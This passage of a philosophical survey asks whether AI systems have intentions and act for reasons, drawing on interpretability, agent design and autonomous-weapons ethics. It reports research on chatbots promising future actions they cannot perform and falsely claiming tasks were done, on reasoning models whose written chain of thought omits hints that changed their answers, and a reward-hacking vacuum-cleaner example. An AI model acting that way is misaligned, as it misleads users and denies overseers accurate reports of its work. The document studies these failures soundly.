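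Other results are less favourable. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses moves from the board using thousands of one-off rules, and models that learn "A is B" have sometimes failed to infer "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though language models meet them more fully. The cleaner's map carries information about the floor and steers the machine, so if that were enough for an intention, the vacuum cleaner would have intentions too.

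Beliefs and desires also require a stable tendency to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for this suggestive but not decisive. Coding agents divide a job into parts, write a plan, follow it, and revise it when a test fails. It is hard to describe this without mentioning goals. However, people set those goals, each session starts afresh, and training seems to produce a mix of tendencies without clear priorities among them. A small change in the wording of a prompt can also change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

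That people set a machine's goals is the least worrying objection to saying it has intentions. A shop assistant whose manager sends him out for a vase still intends to buy a vase. Starting each session without memory matters less once an agent keeps notes that carry over between sessions.

Instability is harder to explain away. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Alternatively, a single goal such as pleasing the user might lie behind every session, and inconsistent answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. Experiments could help decide between these suggestions. If the goal is to please, behaviour should change with what the user seems to want, but not with irrelevant changes in wording.

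### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald start from what models write. They first develop a view they later criticise, that a language model is like a library in that it passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because it descends from a sentence somebody wrote, even if the copier ran by accident. Lederman and Mahowald think that most new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning in a similar way, because the model takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on that text being intelligible.

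New names are harder to explain than inherited ones. When asked to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give some facts, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but GPT-4 can't have inherited this reference from its training data, because nobody there used the name for him. On a standard theory from Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. If GPT-4 had such an intention, that would explain how the name refers to Robespierre.

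A defender of the library view could look for a human intention that makes the model's names refer. It might come from the people who rated the model's answers during training, but models without that training can probably do the task too. It might come from the model's creators, but one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. The user's intentions don't explain the reference either, because a random process could generate the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.

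The last candidate is the reader, whom Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising. But readers can find meaning almost anywhere. If a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before it rains, an English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog would not be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the example gives some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions as interpretationists understand them. This claim doesn't imply that models are conscious, and it is modest, since many philosophers ascribe such states to spiders and fish. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that an opponent could deny that the new name means anything.

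### The case that models mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning only if someone produces them with certain intentions, that language models can't have those intentions, and therefore that nothing a language model writes has a literal meaning.

To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that kind of bat. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention, rather than her audience's interpretation, seems to determine what "bat" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds could belong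 to many possible languages, and something has to tie the speaker to one of them.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that interacting with a community of speakers is enough for a speaker's words to refer. Suppose Lucy reads on a bad website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Kripke pointed out that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using the name to talk about the emperor.

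Both sides in the argument about Robespierre therefore accept, or at least take seriously, the idea that a new name needs an intention behind it. Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that "Marion Starlight" refers to him and count this as evidence of an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are confident that there was no intention, and would infer that the name is meaningless. They say it seems to mean something because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, as we do when an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence. So the dispute is about whether models can have such intentions.

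Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking language models can't have intentions. A model first breaks text into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and gives each a numerical code. They say that "bat" gets the same code whatever it means, so nothing in the model could make it mean the animal. They add that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

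The point about codes is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates the code for a word using the words before it. By the later layers, "bat" after "cricket" can have a different code from "bat" after "vampire". Representing the world can also be a good way for a model to do what it is trained to do, which is to predict text, as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows. Models also go through reinforcement learning, so training no longer rewards only the prediction of human text.

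A model that uses tools can also show what it means by a word through its actions. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a bat for a nine-year-old who has joined a cricket club. The agent searches sports shops, compares sizes and pays. When the seller sends a rubber Halloween bat, the agent arranges a return. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If the same representation guides the search, the purchase and the return, the agent seems to have such a connection. They could still say that the representation is about cricket only because we interpret it that way, but then they would be relying on Searle's distinction and no longer on the codes.

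### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses Searle's distinction to argue that language models can't be morally responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
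4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The premises about commitment draw on ordinary cases. A deliberate lie expresses a commitment, however bad, and we can ask the liar to answer for it. Harm that someone causes during an epileptic seizure expresses no commitment. A person who intends to keep a promise can tell whether she has kept it, and can own up to the promise or repudiate it.

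The claim about language models matters most here, because if it is true, a model has at best the intentions that people ascribe to it. Keshet begins with how models produce text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one from that distribution. The draw makes the output vary, but randomness does not make something the author of what it produces. Models that reason step by step before answering just produce more tokens by the same method. A model may also generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a justification for breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two.

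Keshet is right about randomness, but this shows less than the paper's title suggests. Engineers can turn the randomness off, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Nobody thinks this would give the model an intention, and it is equally hard to see how randomness could take one away. The source of the probabilities matters more. When the Anthropic model writes verse, the probabilities come partly from a representation of the word that will end the line.

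Describing the whole process as statistical doesn't rule out intentions either. Frankish notes that neural mechanisms of some sort produce our own utterances. A biologist could explain how a woman reached for a cup without mentioning her thirst, but she would still have reached for it because she was thirsty.

Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful for the system itself. Against functionalists, Keshet says that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough. But many functionalists also care about what happens in between, which is why Othello-GPT is interesting. Keshet illustrates what is missing with a thermometer, which can malfunction but can't be mistaken. Unlike a broken thermometer, Othello-GPT behaved as a mistaken player would when the researchers edited its internal board. It began to predict moves that suited the edited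 board but were illegal on the real one.

A sceptic can still say that the mistake exists only in our description, and it isn't clear what evidence would change her mind. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, but objects that text-only models have no contact with the things their words are about. But a thermometer is in direct contact with the temperature, and Keshet denies that it has intrinsic intentionality. So contact can't be enough, and Keshet does not say in this argument what would be.

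### Being settled on a plan

A system could have aims without being committed to any of them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that intentions commit people in a way that desires and beliefs alone don't. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to buy a vase at Friday's market. Her decision settles where to buy it, so she stops weighing the market against the department store. She doesn't reconsider whenever she passes a shop, though she would if she heard that the market had closed. Her intention has to fit her other plans, so she can't also plan to be at the office all day on Friday, although she can *want* to do both. It also prompts her to reason about means, such as which bus to take and how much cash to bring.

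Plans of this kind help creatures with limited time. A person can't reconsider everything at every moment, and others can arrange to meet her at the market only if she is likely to be there.

Computer scientists built software on these ideas. A belief-desire-intention program keeps a store of beliefs, a set of goals, and a separate record of the plans it has adopted. In a simple version, it keeps a plan until it reaches the goal or finds that it can't. The programmer has to decide how often the program should reconsider its plans. A delivery robot that reconsidered its route after every metre would hardly move, whereas one that never reconsidered would keep driving towards a closed bridge.

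On the functional account of agency, these programs have simple intentions by design, because the stored plan excludes rival options and starts a search for means. Critics can fairly object that labelling part of a program "intention" doesn't make it one, but the functional account relies on what the plan does.

A language-model agent usually has no such store unless engineers add one. Its plan is text in its record. While "buy the vase from the maker's website" remains there, the agent may well treat the question as settled and stop comparing shops, reason about means by checking the postage, and keep its other plans consistent by not bidding for another vase elsewhere. But the plan may not resist reconsideration, because the agent can reopen the question at any step, and a reworded instruction may be enough to make it do so. Goldstein and Levinstein's problem of instability therefore concerns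 commitment as well as belief.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Chatbots sometimes say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when they cannot run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Models were given 293 requests that call for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a test run finishes. They were tested in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one useful ability to the basic tools: scheduling a task, saving a memory, or passing a request to human staff.

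An automated checker then marked as failures any responses that promised something impossible, falsely reported that the job was done, or promised something possible without calling the tool needed to do it. It did not count honest refusals as failures.

In the setup without tools, when the instructions did not describe how the models ran, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, with 37.2% containing an impossible promise and 8.7% reporting an action that had never happened. OpenAI's larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% and mostly told users that it could not do what they asked.

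The gap between the models is probably real, but its exact size is less certain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own responses as well as those of the other models, and it ran under somewhat different settings. Human annotators also found the checker too strict. Even so, Tang and colleagues calculate that the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5% if every disputed case counted as a success. The failure rate also depended on the type of request. Just over half the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and these produced failures about twice as often as requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands (51.7% against 26.2%, in results that also include a customer-service version of the chatbot).

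The study examines whether a promise was possible to keep when the model made it, not whether an intention lasts. This still bears on intention, because a person can't seriously intend to do what she knows she can't do. Someone who knows she will be under anaesthetic at noon can't intend to phone her sister then. If she doesn't know about the operation, she can intend to phone, but she will fail.

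Some of the chatbots' promises seem to result from this kind of ignorance. When the researchers added a few sentences saying that the model could not act between messages, the small models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Ignorance doesn't explain the remaining failures, because the models had the relevant facts in their instructions. Those promises may just have been what people usually say when someone asks for a reminder.

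The setup with a scheduler is a better test of commitment because the model could keep its promise. An intention to remind someone tomorrow should prompt reasoning about means, and here the means was a single tool call. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the small models failed to make the call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero. Telling the small models how they ran did not reduce their failures in this setup.

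Tang and colleagues also cite two benchmarks from 2026, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which test whether an agent acts on an earlier intention when the right moment comes. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. People are unreliable at it too, and may walk past a postbox carrying a letter they meant to post.

Forgetting doesn't always destroy a person's intention. Someone who forgets to post a letter usually recognises the plan as hers when reminded, feels annoyed, and turns back. A machine agent with the plan in its notes can pick it up again in much the same way, and written notes don't fade. If the plan was only in the record of a session that has ended, the agent has nothing to be reminded of, and giving it the instruction again would be a new start. Human memory loss can be just as complete, so this difference in what usually happens doesn't show that machines can't have lasting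 intentions.

### Telling aims from side effects

People treat what someone aimed at differently from what she merely foresaw, and the criminal law often does too. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a formal test for this distinction. Suppose an effect would have happened whatever the agent did. On their definition, if the agent would then have had no reason to prefer its action to some alternative, it acted in order to bring about that effect.

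A delivery robot can either drive up a garden path or stay where it is. Its reward function gives 10 points for a delivery and subtracts 2 for the trip. The robot predicts that driving up the path will also frighten a dog, which doesn't affect its reward. Going scores 8 and staying scores 0, so the robot goes. The test compares the options again under each supposition.

| Supposition | Score for going | Score for staying | Better option |
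|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 8 | 0 | Go |
| The parcel arrives anyway | 8 | 10 | Stay |
| The dog takes fright anyway | 8 | 0 | Go |

The robot intended to deliver the parcel, because staying would have been better if the parcel would have arrived anyway. It did not intend to frighten the dog, because going would still have been better if the dog would have been frightened anyway.

The result changes if frightening the dog helps the robot deliver the parcel. Suppose the dog is lying in the gateway, and the robot can scare it off by sounding a horn, which lowers its score by 1. Sounding the horn and delivering the parcel scores 7, driving up silently scores minus 2 because the dog blocks the way, and staying scores 0, so the robot sounds the horn. If the dog had been going to run away anyway, the robot could have driven up silently and scored 8. By this test, the robot intended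 to frighten the dog as a means, even though the reward function still gives fright no value.

The robot may have more than one good reason to go. If it carries two parcels worth 10 each, going scores 18. When one delivery is guaranteed whether or not the robot goes, going still scores more than staying, 18 to 10, so it would seem that the robot intended neither delivery. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with such cases by letting the test guarantee several effects together. When both deliveries are guaranteed, staying scores 20, more than going.

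The test can also distinguish an odd strategy from a malfunction. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust may tip its dust back out to earn more reward. If the same dust had been going to land on the floor anyway, the machine would have had no reason to tip it out. In this sense, it tipped the dust out intentionally, to have more to collect.

Designers can do these sums for a simple robot because they wrote its reward function, but nobody has a similar list of values for a language model. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a related definition for machine-learning systems and showed how to use it to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. An experimenter can arrange for an outcome to happen whatever the model does, then see whether the model still acts to bring it about.

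However, even a thermostat can pass a behavioural version of the test, because it leaves the heating off if someone warms the room with a wood fire. The test sorts the effects of a goal-directed system into aims and side effects. Searle could accept every result and still say that the aims were only derived.

Other researchers want to measure how much intention a system shows. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. Investigators would use both measures after an accident to help determine who was responsible.

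*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test for assessing a system before anything goes wrong. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence, and average the scores. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical contract-drafting program would score about 3, and they suggest requiring a lawyer to approve the key clauses it drafts. They note that designers can lower a system's score by giving it less memory, shallower planning or fewer tools.

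Nobody has yet validated the test, and the average could mislead. A system that scored 4 for purpose, foresight and volition, 3 for coherence and 0 for commitment over time might abandon its plan at the first interruption. Yet it would average 3 and fall in the same band as a system that scored 3 on every measure.

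## Practical reasoning in people and machines

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. It ends in an action or an intention, whereas theoretical reasoning ends in a belief. For example, a woman who intends to buy a vase at Friday's market reasons theoretically when she concludes that the market closes at four, and her reasoning becomes practical when it leads her to catch the two o'clock bus.

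In one of Aristotle's examples of a practical syllogism, a man needs a covering and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He has to make what he needs, so he has to make a cloak. Aristotle held that the conclusion is an action, so the man finishes his reasoning by starting to make the cloak.

Anscombe, who revived interest in the practical syllogism in the 1950s, warned against reading it as a proof. If every shop in a town closes at four and this is one of them, then it closes at four, whatever else we learn. But suppose a man decides to make a cloak because he needs a covering and a cloak is a covering. If he then learns that the only wool in the house belongs to his neighbour, his premises no longer justify making the cloak, even though both are still true.

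Practical reasoning includes finding means to a given end, weighing ends against each other, and asking whether an end is worth having. Aristotle thought deliberation was about means, and pointed out that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Anscombe showed why ends also need some explanation. She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he doesn't want it for anything and can't tell us what is good about having it, we don't understand him.

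A robot vacuum cleaner finds simple means when it plans a path, but it doesn't weigh ends, because its designers did that when they wrote its rules. An automated car also weighs ends, because its score for each path combines safety, comfort and progress. Neither machine assesses whether its ends are worth having. A language-model agent can at least write as if it did. If someone asks for a week's holiday with as many cities as possible, the agent can find the trains, weigh an extra city against a night's sleep, and suggest that they might enjoy the week more if they didn't try to see so many cities. Adults can do all of this, though most go for weeks without asking whether their ends are worth having.

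David Hume would have denied that reason alone can tell anyone which ends are worth having. On his view, reason discovers facts, and a fact moves us to act only if it bears on something we already want. He would say that a person who gives up an ambition has found that it conflicts with other things she wants. Kantians reply that reason can condemn an end however much someone wants it. On both views, people have some way of questioning their ends, which the car lacks.

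### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Overtaking would save time, which the car's software scores as a gain of 1. The software estimates a 0.1% chance that overtaking will injure the cyclist, and it scores an injury at −10,000. Waiting scores 0. The expected value of overtaking is the gain plus the chance of harm multiplied by the score for harm:

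1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −9

The car waits. If the engineers had scored an injury at −500, the sum would have been:

1 + 0.001 × (−500) = 0.5

The car would then have overtaken, on the same road and at the same risk to the cyclist. The two options have equal scores when an injury counts as −1,000.

A car that scores an injury at −10,000 can still overtake a cyclist. If it predicts that the road will soon widen and that the risk of injury will fall to 0.005%, overtaking there has an expected value of 0.5, so the car follows the cyclist until then. But nothing it detects on the road can lead it to conclude that 10,000 is too low. A driver in a hurry might catch herself thinking that cyclists shouldn't be on this road anyway, and then feel ashamed of the thought. She has reconsidered how much the cyclist's safety should count, whereas the car applies its score for an injury without reconsidering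 it.

Instead of choosing the weight by hand, engineers can have a system infer it from recordings of careful human drivers, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But the car still can't evaluate whether those drivers are careful enough.

### Looking ahead

Even so, the car waited because it predicted that overtaking might hurt someone, which sounds like a reason. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a system can reasonably be said to act for reasons if it learns by reinforcement and searches ahead with a model of its surroundings.

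The argument builds on a difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) illustrates the difference with AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During its supervised training, AlexNet receives the correct label for each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a score, and its actions help determine the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn that a poor move now can lead to a good position later. Butlin calls this ability sensitivity to instrumental value and treats it as the distinguishing feature of an agent.

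A system can acquire this sensitivity without looking ahead. In a method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this quantity:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the system's estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a game-playing system sacrifices a piece, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a position whose best move it values at 5. If γ is 0.9 and it had valued the sacrifice at 0, the result is −1 + 4.5 − 0 = 3.5. The system raises its estimate of the sacrifice, although the immediate effect was a loss. When it next has to choose, it consults the estimate without considering what the sacrifice would lead to.

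An algorithm called R-Max fills in two tables from experience. One records which situation to expect after each action, and the other records how much reward to expect in each situation. To choose an action, R-Max follows every possible sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps, adds up the expected rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. The tables correspond roughly to the premises of a practical syllogism, since the reward table covers what is worth having and the other covers how to get it.

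The two methods would lead to different decisions if the engineers changed the score for an injury from −10,000 to −500 overnight. A car that looks ahead would overtake the next morning, because it recalculates the value of overtaking each time. A car with only a stored estimate of that value would keep waiting until new experience changed the estimate, like the rat that goes on pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

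Butlin concludes, in a passage Dung quotes, that systems that look ahead act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". However, such a system must learn its model. If programmers supply the whole model, Butlin does not count the system as an agent at all, because it has too little independence from them. Whether an automated car counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how much of its driving is learned.

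Dung objects that this describes control by goals, which is less than acting for reasons. The human brain also calculates the likely results of tiny adjustments to a reaching hand, but a person can't reflect on those calculations or even notice them, so it would be odd to call them her reasons. His own account of acting for reasons therefore includes the ability to reflect on those reasons, although he leaves open whether a less demanding condition would be enough.

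Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes people running for a bus that is about to leave. They might be trying to reach the door in time, or hoping the driver will see them and wait. Often they couldn't say which, because they felt only dismay at the thought of missing the bus. Their running has a purpose and there are good reasons for it, but they don't run because they have noticed those reasons. Butterfill distinguishes actions like this, which happen because they are in fact reasonable, from actions that happen partly because the person takes them to be reasonable.

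The car behind the cyclist is like the people running for the bus. It waits because waiting is reasonable given its scores, but it does not judge whether waiting is reasonable. This supports Butlin's view that the car does more than react, and Dung's view that it does less than a person can. If every action for a reason required reflection, a good deal of human driving would not qualify either. But a person can consider afterwards whether her action was reasonable. When a friend asks why she ran for the bus with another due in two minutes, she may realise that she had no good reason to.

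### Written reasons that may do nothing

Language-model agents can consider such questions, at least in writing. In 2022 Butlin argued that plain language models were not agents, because they learn to predict text that their predictions don't affect. He thought a chatbot could become an agent if it predicted how a user would respond to each possible remark, judged which responses were better, and chose its remarks accordingly. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks in which each command changes what the agent reads next. This training supplies much of what Butlin thought plain language models lacked.

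Many models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. If someone asks such a model whether to overtake the cyclist, it can write an argument that an injury matters far more than a minute's delay. This is practical reasoning about ends only if the argument affects the choice. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that faithful reasoning can still be wrong. A model can also write a sound argument that had no effect on its answer.

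One way to test faithfulness is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Those models are now old, but *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same failure, in which the answer changes to match a misleading hint while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

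Such percentages depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Young that applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and produced faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the methods' classifications sometimes matched barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

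Hint experiments can show that something missing from the reasoning influenced the answer, but the reasoning may also have influenced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore examines both whether the reasoning is enough to determine the answer and whether the answer causally depends on the reasoning. A model might reach an answer directly from the question and then write an argument that fits it. A reader could work out the answer from that argument, but changing the argument would not change the model's answer.

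Other experiments change something partway through a task and test whether the answer changes. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value and uses a program to calculate what the answer should now be. For example, if three tickets cost £36 and a £4 fee brings the total to £40, changing the subtotal to £46 should change the total to £50. A model that still answers £40 is not using the subtotal. The researchers also include a placebo, an edit that doesn't change the meaning and so shouldn't change the answer.

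*RFEval* (2026) runs a similar test with arguments. It adds reasoning that supports a different conclusion, then checks whether the model's position or answer changes. The model must also be consistent whether or not the reasoning is added. It fails, for example, if it accepts an argument that overtaking is safe and then answers "wait" without explaining why.

The same question arises for robots that write out their reasoning before they move. A robot might write that a bottle is blocking the cup and then move the bottle. The strictest standard in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) requires each written step to include everything relevant from the camera image and the earlier steps, so that the text produces the action rather than merely accompanying it. Few people would meet this standard. A cook who thinks "now the onions", for example, still relies on sight and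 habit for everything the thought leaves out.

*Lie to Me* reviews earlier research which found that how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer varies a lot by task. We should expect this if a model needs its notes for a long calculation but can settle an easy question before writing anything. Developers can also make the reasoning matter more by penalising a model in training if its answer stays the same when they alter its reasoning. So there is no general answer to whether a model's written reasons are its real ones. Choices about ends are especially hard to check, because no program can calculate how much a minute's delay is worth.

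### People who give the wrong reasons

People are often wrong about their reasons too. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected them, almost all said it hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer the causes of their choices from common-sense theories about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would, instead of observing those causes.

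Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. When they didn't notice, some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

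These studies count against the argument that language models can't act for reasons because they misreport what influenced them, since by that standard many people don't act for reasons either. But the studies don't show that people and models go wrong in the same way, and their percentages can't be compared because they measure different things. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choices afterwards, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before answering and can use all of it to reach its answer. A person thinking aloud before a decision would be more comparable to the model.

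The human studies also involved choices with little at stake, between options that hardly differed, so they don't show that someone who spent a month deciding whether to leave her job is wrong about why she left. And a stated reason can affect later choices even if it was false when given. A driver who has told her children that she waits behind cyclists because lives matter more than time may feel that she has to wait behind the next one. Researchers could test whether a model's stated reasons also constrain its later choices. If a small change in wording undoes them, they constrain the model much less than the driver's reason constrains her.

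### Moral judgement without a rule book

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argued in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" that machines can't exercise moral judgement. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making each decision, and they wanted an objection to these weapons that better engineering could not remove.

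One of their arguments is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because they could do so only if it were reducible to rules, and it is not. Many philosophers accept that moral judgement is not reducible to rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes down what virtue requires, there will be cases where applying the rules mechanically seems wrong. For example, a rule against crossing a solid white line is usually sensible, but a driver may need to break it to avoid a child who runs into the road.

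The claim about machines is harder to defend. A language model learns from examples how to distinguish a joke from a threat, as children largely do, without anyone writing rules for it. Purves and colleagues relied on Hubert Dreyfus's argument that a system of formal rules could not reproduce human skill, but Dreyfus was mainly criticizing programs whose rules people had written.

They could reply that a trained network is still a set of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. This is true, but it uses "rule" in a different sense. McDowell argued that nobody can state moral principles that a person could apply without judgement, which doesn't imply that no calculation could reach the right verdicts. We can't write down how we recognise a friend's face either, and computers recognise faces very well. Brains reach moral verdicts without a rule book, so we would need a further argument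 to show that computers can't.

A system trained on examples of people's verdicts learns whatever features predict them, which may not be the features that made the verdicts right. If every surrendering soldier in the examples holds a white cloth, the system may learn to look for white cloth and then attack a man who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. Better examples can reduce this danger, so it is not the permanent obstacle that Purves and colleagues were looking for.

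Their other argument doesn't depend on rules. They argue that even a weapon that always made the choice a conscientious soldier would make would not act for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the action. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, add that such states probably require consciousness, in the sense that there is something it is like to have them.

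The success of machine learning therefore does not refute the argument, but the argument now depends on a disputed claim about the mind. Dung assumes that a system can act for reasons without being conscious, and admits that this is controversial. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that the case against the weapons is unsound.

### The right act for no reason

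Even if machines act for no reason, this may not make their actions any worse. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* discusses an example that Purves and colleagues took from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum to show that reasons matter. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. If a florist's computer sent her the flowers by mistake, nobody would have been generous or spiteful to her.

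Purves and colleagues compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the value of the lives he takes. Many people would object to a government that deliberately recruited an army of such soldiers, however well they behaved. But Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones, such as hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that such a machine is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons.

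Whether the machine is preferable to soldiers depends on how much good and bad reasons count. Suppose soldiers act for a good reason nine times out of ten and out of hatred once. If a good reason makes an act better by some amount, the machine is preferable only if hatred makes an act worse by more than nine times that amount. Someone who thinks that bad reasons make an act worse but good reasons never make it better will prefer the machine. Someone who weighs them equally should prefer the soldiers, provided that both kill the same people.

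Autonomous weapons and soldiers might not kill the same people. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection to the weapons could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* questions whether soldiers need the right intention at all. Since soldiers act under orders, it may be enough for their commanders to have it.

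The paper adds that Purves and colleagues have not clearly distinguished weapons from driverless cars. They had replied that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely face lethal choices. But enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so the paper argues that only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison. That would make the difference between weapons and cars much smaller.

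If the car waits, the cyclist is as safe as she would be in front of a driver who cared about her. The driver's reasons still matter to the cyclist because they help her predict what the driver will do next. A driver who waits because she doesn't want to hurt anyone will also wait behind a man on a mobility scooter, even if she has never seen one on that road, but a car trained without examples of mobility scooters might not. A good record on unfamiliar roads could reassure the cyclist about the car in a similar way, though she might still dislike that her safety depends on a number. In that case she should complain to the engineers, because they were able to think about what the number should be.

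## Where goals come from and whether the agent could do otherwise

The engineers who set the score a self-driving car assigns to an injury could have picked another number, but the car could not. Many people would generalise from this that machines only do what they were made to do, while people choose. They might mean that a machine's values aren't its own because somebody installed them, that it can never aim at anything except what its makers rewarded, or that it has no free will. Anyone who uses one of these claims to excuse machines from blame has to check that it doesn't also excuse people.

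### Brainwashing a philosopher

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that a robot's history may prevent it from being responsible for what it does. They suppose that engineers have made a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and adopt those it has the best reasons for. Even this robot may not be responsible, they argue, because of how it came to be that way. They assume all these features because people who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as emotions, and roboticists can always promise to build the missing feature into the next model.

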